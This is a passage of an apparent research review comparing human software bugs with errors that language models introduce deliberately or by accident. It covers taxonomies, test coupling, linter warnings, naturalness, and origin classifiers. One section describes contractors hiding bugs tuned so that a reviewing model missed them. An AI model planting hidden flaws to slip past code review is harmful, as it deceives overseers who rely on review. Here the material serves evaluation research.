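When the request named four types of bug, GPT-4 used them about equally. When the request also gave their frequencies, GPT-4 moved only slightly towards them. The total variation distance from the students' bugs fell from 0.60 without guidance to 0.44 with the names and 0.35 with the frequencies. Each API call produced only five bugs, which makes an exact match difficult, but a model following the frequencies would have produced three that read past the end, while GPT-4 averaged one and a half. Two independent coders agreed well on the classes (kappa 0.81), so labelling mistakes can't explain much of the difference between GPT-4 and the students.

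In *LLM-itation is the Sincerest Form of Data*, the same group (Leinonen, MacNeil and colleagues, 2024) also compared how faulty programs behave. They had GPT-4o write incorrect solutions to 20 exercises from courses in C and Dart. The model wrote each program from scratch, so the errors were deliberate but not injected into human code. For each test, the researchers compared the share of faulty student programs that passed with the share of faulty model programs that did.

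They found no significant difference for Dart. That is weak evidence of similarity, because the ten Dart exercises had only a few tests each. For C, the ten exercises had 200 tests in total, and the model's programs differed significantly from the students' unless the request included how often students failed each test. Even then, the individual exercises differed widely:

| C exercise | Average pass rate, students' faulty programs | Average pass rate, GPT-4o's, given students' failure rates |
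|---|---|---|
| Find the largest prime below a limit | 81% | 84% |
| Strike out a word in a phrase | 58% | 10% |
| Find the most profitable run of days | 55% | 20% |
| Add one to a very long number | 40% | 73% |
| All ten exercises | 55% | 47% |

The statistical test pooled the exercises, so bugs that were too severe in one partly offset bugs that were too mild in another. The average gap per exercise was 21 percentage points when the request included the failure rates and 19 when it didn't. By that measure, including the rates was no better than the basic request, even though only the request with the rates passed the significance test.

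Two sets of faulty programs can also have the same pass rate on each test but contain different bugs. Suppose that in both sets, half of the programs fail test 1 and half fail test 2. In one set, half of the programs could share a bug that breaks both tests. In the other, half could have a bug that breaks only test 1, and the rest a bug that breaks only test 2. Leinonen and colleagues didn't examine the bugs themselves and suggest that others do so.

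### Copying the mistake but not its surroundings

Showing a model real bugs makes its output more like them, but not in every respect. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) worked with Java exceptions, which interrupt a program when something goes wrong, such as when it tries to use an object that doesn't exist. They searched four collections of human bugs and found only 170 suitable pairs of faulty and fixed methods. They showed Claude Opus 4.7 one or two pairs at a time, with the changed lines marked, and asked for a new pair with the same kind of mistake. After validation, 4,275 pairs remained. The model also wrote the surrounding code, so these errors, too, were not injected into human code.

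The generated methods had nearly the same size and structure as the real ones. Their median length was 174 tokens, compared with 160 for the 157 real methods left after the researchers set aside 13 large ones. The similarity is partly by design, since most requests included a target size and Eslamloo and Roy had chosen Claude Opus 4.7 from six models because its output matched real methods best in structure.

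Features that the request didn't specify are more informative. Eslamloo and Roy counted 13 language constructs, such as type conversions and array accesses, for each type of exception. They found no significant difference between real and generated code in 74 of 85 comparisons, and in the other 11 the generated code had fewer. For example, real methods with a missing-object bug contained 0.46 type conversions on average, while generated ones contained 0.07. The constructs that caused the exceptions were not less common in the generated code, so the model had reproduced the mistake but simplified the code around it.

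When the examples had more than 25 statements, it also made the new methods shorter, typically about four fifths as long. A reviewer may find a bug more easily when there is less unrelated code around it. However, GPT-5.5 identified the faulty version in 98% of real pairs and 97% of generated ones, so the simpler surrounding code made no visible difference to a strong model that could see the fix.

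In a trial without examples, GPT-4o's methods with a missing-object bug had a median of 3 statements, compared with 9 for the real ones. When asked for methods that wrongly reject a valid argument, it tended to write the reverse, a method that fails to reject an invalid argument and a "fix" that adds the rejection. Eslamloo and Roy then explicitly prohibited this, but 59 of the 62 invalid pairs in their next sample still had the same problem. GPT-4o apparently has a strong tendency to treat a missing check as the bug. Missing checks are also common among human bugs, so in this case the model's tendency looks human, even though it made the pairs invalid.

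### What training gains say about realism

If a repair agent learns more from one collection of bugs than from another, the better collection may be more like the real bugs in the final exam. Sonwane and colleagues interpret their results this way. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs, then gave copies of it about 1,200 further solved examples from one collection each:

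| Further training | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| BugInstruct | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| FeatAdd | 51.9% |

FeatAdd's lead over BugInstruct is about ten of the 500 issues. Sonwane and colleagues averaged three test runs per model, but they appear to have trained each model only once, so part of the lead may be luck. With a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, the same further training on FeatAdd lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

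Even if FeatAdd's lead is real, it can't simply reflect realism, because FeatAdd also beat R2E-Gym, which consists of code that people wrote. FeatAdd's bugs are harder and involve more files, either of which could make them better exercises. SWE-smith's rewrites were also better exercises than its requested bugs, but they were much longer, which could explain the difference.

Wu and colleagues' results show that the difficulty of bugs can matter a lot even when they come from the same source. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair bugs that one procedure had planted in machine-learning projects, and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from general software. Training on a full range of difficulties raised the model's score from 24% to 33%, while training only on easy exercises lowered it to 17% and training only on hard ones lowered it to 22%. The full range also included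 more solved examples, so difficulty isn't the only possible explanation. Still, the same kind of injected bug either helped or harmed the model, depending on how the researchers assembled the exercises.

A better test of realism would compare two collections with equal numbers of bugs, similar solve rates and similar patch sizes, but different class profiles. If training on the collection with the more human profile still produced the better agent, difficulty and size could not explain the difference.

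Training can give stronger evidence when the synthetic collection is larger than the real one but produces a worse classifier. Eslamloo and Roy trained a simple classifier to recognise faulty methods and tested it on real ones. Its score was the probability that it rated a random faulty method as more suspicious than a random fixed one, with 0.5 being chance. Training on about 136 real pairs of faulty and fixed methods gave a score of 0.64. Training on roughly 3,000 generated pairs gave only 0.57, or 0.59 when the classifier was also given the type of exception. The generated methods were similar in size and structure to the real ones but evidently lacked something useful that the real ones had.

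The score rose to 0.83 when the training set included methods generated from the same bugs used in the test. None of the generated methods was a close copy of a real one, so they must have kept subtler traces of the bugs they were generated from. If synthetic training data contains such traces of the test bugs, it can seem to prepare a model for human bugs better than it does.

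## Errors models make when they are trying to be correct

Some of the strongest claims that language models make unhuman mistakes come from studies in which researchers had a model write programs from descriptions, without asking for bugs, and examined the errors. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, sorted such errors into ten patterns and judged most of them unlike human bugs. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, conclude that "LLMs make a different kind of mistakes than humans". Granger and colleagues applied these findings to injected errors. A model writes the code in both cases, but the findings may not hold for errors it was asked to make.

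These are accidental model errors, though, and they arise differently. A model that writes `count_between` from a one-line description may not realise that callers can give the bounds in either order. A model that receives the finished function and has to plant a bug in it can see the calls to `min` and `max`. It doesn't have to work out what the function should do or guess the names of other functions, because the correct code already contains the answers. Accidental errors also mostly sit in functions that a model wrote from start to finish, so the code around them isn't human either. (The FeatAdd bugs, which an agent made while extending human projects, are an exception.)

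The evidence is still relevant because a model asked to inject bugs might choose the same mistakes it often makes by accident. But we can't assume that it does, since Sonwane and colleagues found that the mix of bug classes differed when one agent produced bugs on request and by accident.

### Ten patterns in 333 bugs

Tambon and colleagues examined 333 faulty Python functions written by three early models (CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex). Each model received the first line of a function from an open-source project and the programmer's short description of it. Two researchers independently labelled each faulty function with an error pattern, adding a new pattern when none fitted. Their labels matched for about 78% of the functions before they discussed the rest.

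The table shows the ten patterns. Their shares add up to 100% even though about 38% of the functions received more than one label, so they are presumably shares of all labels. The last two columns relate the patterns to ODC, IBM's scheme for classifying defects by their fix, and to mutation operators. Tambon and colleagues did not make these comparisons, so the columns are only one reasonable reading.

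| Pattern | Share | Example | Nearest ODC type | Could a mutation operator make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 20.8% | Looks up one character instead of converting a number to text | Algorithm | No |
| Missing corner case | 15.3% | Recognises some names for the local computer but not all | Checking or algorithm | Often, by deleting code |
| Silly mistake | 9.6% | Both branches of an `if` do the same thing | Algorithm | Sometimes, by fixing the condition as true |
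| Hallucinated object | 9.6% | Calls a function that nobody has written | Algorithm or interface | Yes, but tools avoid it |
| Incomplete generation | 9.6% | Stops partway through the function | Algorithm or function | Yes, by deleting statements |
| Wrong attribute | 8.6% | Reads a property that the object doesn't have | Interface | Only by swapping names |
| Non-prompted consideration | 8.2% | Sorts a list that should keep its order | Algorithm | Rarely, as operators seldom add steps |
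| Prompt-biased code | 6.5% | Works only for the example in the description | Algorithm | No |
| Syntax error | 6.1% | Omits a closing parenthesis | None, as the program cannot run | Yes, but tools discard it |
| Wrong input type | 5.9% | Asks for the smallest item in a list of classes | Interface | Only by swapping arguments |

Nine of the ten patterns fit an ODC category, but this is weak evidence that they are similar to human bugs, because ODC is meant to cover every defect. The table is more useful for separating faults from their causes, since several patterns describe how a model arrived at a fault rather than what is wrong with the code.

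Prompt-biased code is the clearest case. One description asked for each corner of a polygon together with its two neighbours, and gave an example with four corners. Codex wrote out the answer for four corners, shown here with a shorter variable name:

```python
return [(v[-1], v[0], v[1]), (v[0], v[1], v[2]),
        (v[1], v[2], v[3]), (v[2], v[3], v[0])]
```

The code fails for a triangle and gives too few results for a pentagon. The fix is a loop, so this is an ordinary algorithm fault. A beginner who tried only the worked example could have written the same lines, and a reader could not tell from them whether a person or a model wrote the code.

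People misread requirements too, and the resulting code may be as far from the right answer as a model's. People also add unwanted steps. A few of the human bugs that Just and colleagues found consisted of extra code. Models may add such steps more often, which would be a difference in proportion.

Tambon and colleagues consider only misinterpretations and missing corner cases similar to human bugs, and these two categories account for 36% of the labels. They relied on their own judgement and a survey of 34 people who work with language models, and did not label any human bugs. They also point out that code editors would warn a programmer about many of the other mistakes.

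That argument concerns only the mistakes that survive in finished human code. Syntax errors, hallucinated objects, wrong attributes and wrong input types account for 30% of the labels, and they usually stop a Python program at or before the faulty line. A programmer who typed one would normally notice on the first run and fix it without leaving a record. The models in this study could not run their code, so the comparison is between a model's first draft and a person's finished work. The proper baseline would be human first drafts.

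Some of the descriptions would also have misled a person. One said only that the function should check whether a host is the local one, but the correct function checks the machine's own network name. In another task, a stray line break made the description ambiguous, and up to 72% of the labels for that task were "missing corner case".

The mix of patterns also depended on the model. Missing corner cases made up 24% of Codex's labels and 6% of CodeGen's, while silly mistakes made up 8% and 15%, respectively. Because the mix varied this much between models of the same generation, these figures are weak evidence about the mix in a model from 2026.

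### Names that do not exist

Hallucinated names are the best candidate for a new class of fault. In one example, Codex had to turn file paths into search patterns. It wrote a loop that called a nonexistent function, `find_path_to_glob`, on each path. Tambon and colleagues noticed that models struggling with a task sometimes call a made-up function to do the main part of the work, naming it with words from the task description.

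Human bugs often involve wrong names too. Unlike the names models invent, however, the wrong names in the Java bugs that Karampatsis and Sutton collected normally refer to something that exists, because Java won't compile code that uses an undefined variable.

People also write names that don't exist while they work. A programmer who plans from the top down may call a helper function before writing it, and anyone can misremember what a library function is called. But the programmer then writes the helper or looks up the right name. Sonwane and colleagues sorted human and synthetic bugs into the same ten classes, one of which was a missing import or name.

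Invented names also become rarer when models improve or when something checks their output. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) had models redo 212 real changes to C projects, mostly bug fixes of 4 to 15 lines. Between 2 and 32 of the results failed to compile, depending on the model. Invented names are only one cause of compile failures, so they affected at most 1% of the best model's attempts, not counting names that cause errors only in later stages.

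Calls to nonexistent functions may well be a new cause of faults, and they may be more common in model drafts than in human ones. Showing that they are a new class of fault would require a collection of human drafts in which they almost never occur.

There is even less reason to expect invented names among injected errors. The model is given code that already contains the real names, and requests for subtle bugs discourage errors that crash the program immediately. A model could still invent a name deliberately, and the resulting crash would satisfy a filter that requires a failing test.

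### Familiar mistakes

Other studies of accidental errors found many that people also make. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, and classified each error by its cause and its place in the code. Four researchers developed and refined the classes over several rounds, and their agreement on causes rose from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.84.

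Many of the examples could come from a textbook on mutation testing. One model wrote `n <= 8` where the task required `n >= 8`. Another removed lowercase vowels from a text but left the capitals, and a third counted distinct letters without first converting them to lowercase. GPT-3.5 wrote a function for converting numbers to another base that returned an empty string for zero. The function passed all of HumanEval's tests, and the researchers found the error only by checking the solutions by hand.

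The scheme also has classes for output that contains only comments or a statement that does nothing. A programmer would rarely submit either as a finished solution. But 497 of the 557 wrong solutions (89%) came from four models that solved between 12% and 34% of the tasks. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, produced only 18 of them. The classes therefore mostly describe errors by models that failed most of the tasks.

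Wang, Zhou and colleagues also report that most errors covered several lines and needed substantial repair. Human bug fixes are often smaller, but they correct small faults left in working projects. A wrong attempt at a whole function needs more repair, whether a person or a model wrote it. The six models made errors in similar places, but the causes varied considerably, even on the same task.

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that model errors overlap with human bugs. The researchers gave Codex and two other families of models the code before each of 16,899 one-statement bugs from Karampatsis and Sutton's collection. Each model wrote the next statement, and the researchers checked whether it matched the human bug or the human fix.

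Most of the completions checked by hand matched neither the known human bug nor its fix. Among those that matched one word for word, the models produced the bug up to twice as often as the fix. Codex also assigned similar probabilities to the bugs and the fixes, so its probabilities did not distinguish between them.

Memorization may explain part of this result. Codex was trained on public code from GitHub, and the bugs in this collection typically stayed in their projects for around 240 days before anyone fixed them, so the model may have seen the faulty versions during training. Every test case was also a place where a person had made a mistake, so the twofold ratio doesn't apply to code in general.

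The experiment counted only exact matches with known human bugs, so it cannot show what share of a model's mistakes are human-like. It does show that some of them are the same mistakes people make. If models learn some of their mistakes from people, we should expect considerable overlap.

### Warnings without failures

The largest comparison of human and model-written code uses linters, which are programs that read code without running it and warn about suspicious patterns. Cotroneo and colleagues collected 507,044 human-written functions from GitHub, 285,249 in Python and 221,795 in Java. ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote a version of every function from its description. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen also received the function's first line, which lists its parameters. Before running the linters, the researchers assigned each of the 576 linter rules to an ODC type.

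The warnings about human code and model code were very different. In Python, most warnings about human code were of the interface type, while the most frequent warning for every model was an unused argument, which is of the assignment type. In Java, human code had many warnings about complicated methods, while DeepSeek-Coder's most common warnings concerned fields that could have been constants and leftover print statements.

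These are linter warnings, and code that triggers one can still work correctly. If every warning marked a bug, 55% of the human Python functions would be faulty. If `count_between` had a fourth parameter that it never used, for example, the linter would report an assignment defect, but the function would still return the right answer. Conversely, none of the three faults in the first section's example would cause a warning of this sort, because `<`, `set(values)` and `low, high = a, b` are all ordinary code.

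The set-up probably explains some of the contrast. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen were given the human function's parameters and a short description, which may not explain what each parameter is for. The human programmer knew, and could see the rest of the project. Code that leaves an unexplained parameter unused triggers a warning. ChatGPT, which received only the description, had 33,000 unused arguments in Python, not far above the 27,000 in human code. DeepSeek-Coder had 112,000 and Qwen had 213,000.

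A single rule also accounted for nearly half of the warnings about human Python code (202,259 of 429,247). Python programmers begin a name with an underscore to show that code outside the class shouldn't use it, and the linter warns when outside code does. Such use is common in large projects and often intentional. Without this rule, the interface type's share of the human warnings would fall from more than half to about a fifth.

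This design also could not have revealed a new class of fault. A mistake that no rule describes triggers no warning, and each warning is counted under the type that the researchers assigned to its rule before they saw any code. They excluded rules about imports and packages, which make little sense for isolated functions, so a model that relied on an invented library would not have stood out. Yet Cotroneo and colleagues mention invented libraries when they ask whether existing schemes are adequate for AI-written code.

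Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) extended the study in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, adding 280,518 functions in C, and concluded that the profiles "differ in kind". Their C results suggest otherwise. The five most common warnings for OpenAI's model and for Qwen were the same five as for human code, but they occurred at different rates. Unused parameters made up 7.8% of the warnings for human code, 11.8% for OpenAI's model, 22.1% for Qwen and 31.5% for DeepSeek-Coder.

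These are differences in proportion, and the models differ more from each other than the closest model differs from people. The human functions were also about twice as long as the models' versions on average, which gives a linter more complicated code to warn about.

Improta and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and its code still triggered warnings on about two thirds of them. They had drawn these tasks from a benchmark of functions especially prone to warnings, so the result shows that newer models still trigger the same rules but doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary work.

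### Agents' bugs in real projects

Cotroneo and colleagues took ChatGPT's functions from HMCorp, a dataset that *Between the Commits* (2026) dates to the time of ChatGPT-3.5. Today's agents edit existing projects, run the tests and revise their changes before anyone sees them. This removes many of the kinds of crashes found in the older studies and makes it fairer to compare the agents' code with finished human code.

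Several studies from 2026 follow agents' changes in public projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 by people in the same projects, and followed the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from people. A single profile of "AI bugs" would hide the differences between agents, as it would in the C results.

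Most of this research measures how often agents' changes lead to bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds bug fixes by searching for words such as "crash" and "fix", then traces the corrected code back to the change that introduced the bug. Researchers could use the same method to collect bugs introduced by agents and by humans, then classify both sets together to compare the kinds of bugs in each.

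*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) measures how often an agent made the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. This happened less often than agents' share of all changes predicts. The ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

This is evidence against the idea that agents fill projects with bugs, but the ratio includes only fixes by people, and agents make many fixes themselves. More than half of Claude Code's changes had descriptions that mentioned fixing a bug. If people usually ask the agent to repair its own mistakes, those mistakes will be missing from the ratio.

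Studies also disagree about how much follow-up work AI-written code gets. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Rahman and Shihab that people modify agents' code less often than human code, but that more of the modifications are corrections. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that changes involving AI were smaller but needed more follow-up work. The studies may disagree because they identify AI-written code differently. The higher share of corrections could mean that agents' code has more bugs, or that people rarely change it for other reasons.

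Agents' rejected pull requests are not a good substitute for a collection of bugs. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites another study, which found that only 35.7% of these rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran detectors of AI-written code on a collection of human-labelled bugs to find those that a model might have written. The detectors flagged 10.79% of the bugs from a national database of security flaws and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs automatically.

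Ji and colleagues had no record of who wrote the code, and their detectors may be unreliable. In the eight projects they followed from 2021 to 2025, the detectors flagged a smaller share of code as AI-written over time, although developers were using language models much more by the end. Newer models may be harder to detect, or many of the flagged passages may be human-written. Either way, the origin of the flagged bugs is too uncertain for them to serve as a sample of model errors.

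None of these comparisons uses a single fault taxonomy to classify agents' and humans' bugs from the same projects. Their results on frequency cannot show whether the bugs differ in kind, because agents and humans could make equally many mistakes of quite different types.

### The hardest errors and the tests that miss them

Hamidi and colleagues claim that models make a different kind of mistake, and they base this claim on behaviour. About seven in ten human bugs are coupled to at least one mutant, so tests that kill mutants have a good chance of exposing them. If such tests regularly missed models' errors, that would be evidence that the errors differ in kind.

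They used five fairly recent models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write 233,300 solutions to tasks from four sets of Python problems. A solution counted as faulty if it gave a different output from the reference solution on at least one test. This left 73,785 faulty programs, which they reduced in two steps:

1. They removed 43,272 programs that were easy to expose, keeping only those that fewer than a quarter of the tests triggered.
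2. From the remaining 30,513, they kept the hardest one for each combination of task and model, which left 6,066.

A model then wrote tests for each of these programs. The researchers repeatedly drew small suites from those tests, each matching the full set on one of three measures: statements run, branches covered (taking both sides of each decision), or mutants killed. They measured how often a suite triggered the fault and how often its oracles also detected it.

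| Suites chosen by | Faults triggered, average of all 20 task sets and models | Faults triggered, weighted by number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 37% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 44% |
| Mutation testing | 32.2% | about 40% |

The published averages give equal weight to a combination with 14 faults and one with 912. Weighting each combination by its number of faults raises all three rates and moves mutation testing ahead of statement coverage. Detection was far lower, at around 1 to 2% by any standard.

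Triggering rates are low largely because of how Hamidi and colleagues chose the faults. They kept 8% of the faulty programs, chosen because few tests exposed them, and had only about ten generated tests per fault to choose from. If each test has a 10% chance of triggering a fault, three independent tests will trigger it 27% of the time and five will trigger it 41% of the time. Rates between 30 and 45% are therefore unsurprising for hard faults and small suites, whether people or models made the mistakes.

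Each model also worked half of the time from the original task description and half of the time from a version deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or otherwise misleading. Suppose the description of `count_between` no longer mentioned that the bounds could arrive in either order. A model that assumed the lower bound came first would have written a reasonable program, but it would count as faulty because the reference solution handles both orders. A person given the same description could easily make the same assumption.

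The very low detection rates reflect the test oracles, the outputs that the tests treat as correct. The model that wrote the tests could see the faulty program, and models tend to write tests that confirm what the code they are shown does. If `count_between([3, 3, 5], 7, 3)` wrongly returns 0, such a test may expect 0, so it triggers the fault and still passes. The same would happen with a human bug.

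To reduce the problem, Hamidi and colleagues took inputs that triggered a fault and had a model write new checks from the task description, with the code hidden. For suites chosen by mutation testing, detection rose by several percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. It didn't change for the other two kinds of suite, although their tests triggered about as many faults. Better checks should improve detection even on the same inputs, so the explanation Hamidi and colleagues give, that only the checks had changed, doesn't account for this result.

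Above all, no human faults went through the same procedure. The figure of seven in ten comes from collections that nobody had reduced to the hardest 8%, and from tests that developers wrote to expose each bug. It also measures coupling to individual mutants, whereas Hamidi and colleagues measured how often whole suites triggered a fault, so the two figures cannot be compared.

Mutation testing's weak performance isn't peculiar to model errors either, since Papadakis and colleagues saw something similar with human bugs. Hamidi and colleagues also chose their test suites by coverage of the faulty program. When the fault is a missing check, as in the leap-year example, that program contains no code for the check that could be mutated.

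Models' mistakes look different in the programs that Hamidi and colleagues discarded. About 59% of all the faulty programs were easy to expose by their standard, and the typical one gave a wrong output on about a third of the tests. Offutt and Hayes's mutants went wrong on a similar share of inputs on average, but Hamidi and colleagues had added tests designed to reveal differences, which makes faults look easier to find.

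A fair version of the experiment would need people's wrong solutions to similar tasks, such as the faulty contest entries collected in ConDefects. Researchers could select the hardest faults from each group by the same rule, run the same test generator on all of them, and count how many are coupled to at least one mutant. They could test errors that a model injected into correct solutions the same way, as a third group.

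## Telling the origin of an error, and programs that contain both

If injected errors differ in kind from human bugs, a reader who sees only the faulty code should be able to tell them apart. Researchers can test this by mixing the two, having people or a classifier label the origin of each error, and counting the correct labels.

### What a correct guess shows

Beating chance isn't enough to show a difference in kind, because a difference in proportions also helps someone guess. In the invented example used earlier to compare class profiles, checking faults made up 30% of the human bugs and 45% of the injected errors. A classifier that knew only these profiles could answer "injected" for every checking fault and "human" for everything else. It would be right about 45 of 100 injected errors and 70 of 100 human bugs, or 57.5% overall. With equal numbers of each, the best accuracy that class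 labels allow is

accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

where d is the total variation distance between the two profiles, 0.15 in this example. Accuracy near 100% would mean that the classes hardly overlap, which would be a difference in kind.

A classifier that reads the code can also use clues that have nothing to do with the error, so a fair test has to hold four things equal:

- The program: if the human bugs come from web frameworks and the injected errors from contest puzzles, recognising the subject is enough. Ideally, one copy of a correct program gets the human bug and another copy gets the injected error.
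- The style: a model that rewrites a function to add a bug may also rename variables or tidy the layout.
- The number of faults: if one group has two faults per program, a classifier can simply count them.
- The difficulty: if the human bugs survived testing and the injected errors had to fail a test, an obvious fault is probably injected.

Comparing two kinds of error in the same program is difficult. Mahmud compared accidental model errors with rule-generated mutants on the same 42 circuit designs. But a model had written each accidentally faulty circuit from scratch, while each mutant differed from the correct version in a single operation. A reader could therefore learn to tell the two groups apart by style without finding any bug.

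It also helps to ask a classifier for its reasons, because it could give the right origin for the wrong reason. Models that review circuits sometimes make a similar mistake. When Mahmud checked 1,309 cases in which a model had correctly called a circuit faulty, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty circuits but correctly explained only 41% of them.

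### Readers and model judges

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with Python experience to label bugs as real or synthetic. The real bugs came from GitHub issues. A model produced the synthetic ones by rewriting functions and classes without seeing the original code, so those bugs were accidental rather than injected.

Of the 377 labels, 55% were correct. The participants called 45% of the synthetic bugs synthetic, but also 35% of the real ones. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if nobody could tell the difference and every label were independent. The labels were not independent, because each person gave about 34 of them, so the evidence is weaker than that.

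The participants also saw each bug's fix, its error log and a short description written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The descriptions may have made the two groups of bugs seem more alike, but the fixes may have made them easier to tell apart, since a model probably wrote the fixes for the synthetic bugs.

Requested errors may be easier to recognise. When engineers in *SWE-at-Scale* chose the more typical of two bugs, they picked requested ones much less often than accidental ones.

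*DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges instead. GPT-4 injected named types of bug into people's solutions to puzzles from LeetCode, a programming practice site. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet then compared these errors with bugs of the same type from QuixBugs, a collection based on a programming challenge, and chose which seemed more likely to occur in practice. GPT-4 chose the injected error in 57% of 420 comparisons and Claude 3 Sonnet in 53%.

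Tian and colleagues conclude that the injected errors don't differ significantly from real bugs, but a judge that consistently finds injected errors more realistic is distinguishing the two groups. Claude's 53% could easily be chance, but GPT-4's 57% probably isn't. GPT-4 also wrote the injected errors, and the two collections contained different programs, so its preference may have had little to do with the bugs.

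Comparing only bugs of the same type also hides differences in how often each type occurs. QuixBugs includes missing function calls and missing lines, and DebugBench has no matching type for either. Omissions are common among human bugs and seem to be less common among injected errors, so a classifier might use them to tell the two apart.

### When people plant the bugs

Some features of injected errors may arise because the bugs are planted on purpose, whether by a person or a model. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that a reviewing model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

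The planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than ChatGPT's own errors that people had already caught. If a language model had produced bugs like these under the same instructions, readers might have called them typical of a machine.

Model reviewers also looked better on planted bugs than on ChatGPT's own errors. On planted bugs, raters preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own errors, they preferred reviews by CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to review code, 63% of the time. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs and had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them. A reviewer trained on injected errors could similarly fail to report types of human bugs that are rare among those errors.

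McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise code that a contractor had tampered with. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with model size. The classifiers learned from pairs of good and bad code, so they could succeed by noticing that something was wrong, without recognising that someone had put it there on purpose. This makes the result weaker evidence about origin than it seems.

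McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the planted bugs were quite different from natural model errors. They suggest training models to insert bugs instead, which might make the bugs more like the errors that models make by accident, but not necessarily more like human bugs.

### Surprising code

A classifier could also use how predictable the code is. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested whether human bugs are unusually surprising to a statistical language model. Their model was far simpler than today's. It estimated the probability of each token from how often it followed the same few tokens elsewhere in the project and in the same file. The entropy of a line with N tokens is the average surprise per token, measured in bits:

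H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(token | its context)

Ray and colleagues collected 8,296 bug-fixing changes from ten Java projects and treated every line that a fix removed as buggy. For fixes that removed at most two lines, the buggy lines were about 1.7 bits more surprising than other lines. Each extra bit means that the tokens are, on average, half as probable, so tokens in the buggy lines were about a third as probable as those in other lines. The entropy fell by about 1.6 bits after the fix.

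In one bug, a programmer working on Netty, a networking library, called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`. Correcting the name reduced the line's entropy from 5.96 to 1.34 bits. In another bug, a programmer copied a line that mentioned `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. Correcting that name raised the entropy by 5.75 bits, because the faulty line was familiar and the correct one was new to the project.

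Buggy lines and other lines overlap heavily in how surprising they are. For the smallest fixes, buggy lines scored 0.56 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random buggy line would be more surprising than a random other line about 65% of the time. When the researchers included fixes that removed up to 30 lines, the difference fell to 0.26 standard deviations, which lowers that share to about 57%. Larger fixes probably remove many lines that are not themselves wrong.

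Naturalness could separate injected errors from human bugs if one group were consistently more surprising, but it isn't obvious which group that would be. Language models tend to write probable code, and µBERT keeps only the five most likely replacements for a hidden token. But to plant a bug, a model must depart from the correct code, which is often the most likely continuation.

The result would also depend on which model measures the surprise. A model similar to the one that wrote the errors might give them a high probability for that reason alone. Newer models may also give human bugs a higher probability than the model that Ray and colleagues used. In the study by Jesse and colleagues, Codex gave one-statement human bugs about the same probability as their fixes. A useful test would put a human bug and an injected error in the same place in the same program and score both with several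 models.

### A dataset with both kinds of error

*Tricky²*, by Granger and colleagues, comes closer to such a test than most datasets because its human bugs and injected errors come from the same contest tasks. It builds on TrickyBugs, which contains 3,043 faulty human-written programs for 324 tasks and 1,361 corrected programs. GPT-5 and a smaller open model from OpenAI each injected one error into every program.

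| Program | Human bug | Injected error | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original faulty program | Yes | No | 3,043 |
| Faulty program with an injected error | Yes | Yes | 6,086 |
| Corrected program with an injected error | No | Yes | 2,722 |

The last two rows make up the 8,808 programs with an injected error. The model was asked to preserve existing bugs, add exactly one new one, and leave comments and formatting alone. Leaving those alone helps keep the style equal. The request also listed five classes of error from a survey of learners' logic errors, so it isn't evidence of resemblance that the injected errors fit those classes.

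Granger and colleagues checked only whether the injected programs had valid syntax and compiled, not whether the new error changed the program's behaviour or whether the human bug was still there. Some of the corrected programs in *Tricky²* may therefore still be correct after the injection. Tian and colleagues did require each of GPT-4's errors to make the program fail a test. They also rejected unsuitable explanations and comments that gave the bug away, and about a fifth of the 3,000 candidates failed one of these checks.

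The human bugs were also selected for difficulty, while the injected errors were not. The full title of TrickyBugs describes its bugs as corner-case bugs in plausible programs. A classifier could therefore guess that an error is injected if the program fails on every input, and human if it fails only on an empty list.

For a first trial, Granger and colleagues selected 135 difficult programs, 45 from each group, divided equally among C++, Java and Python. A model labelled the errors in each program as human, model-made or mixed. The paper charts how often the model chose each label but doesn't state its accuracy, which can't be worked out from these counts. If the model used each label 45 times, for example, it could have been right about every program or about none.

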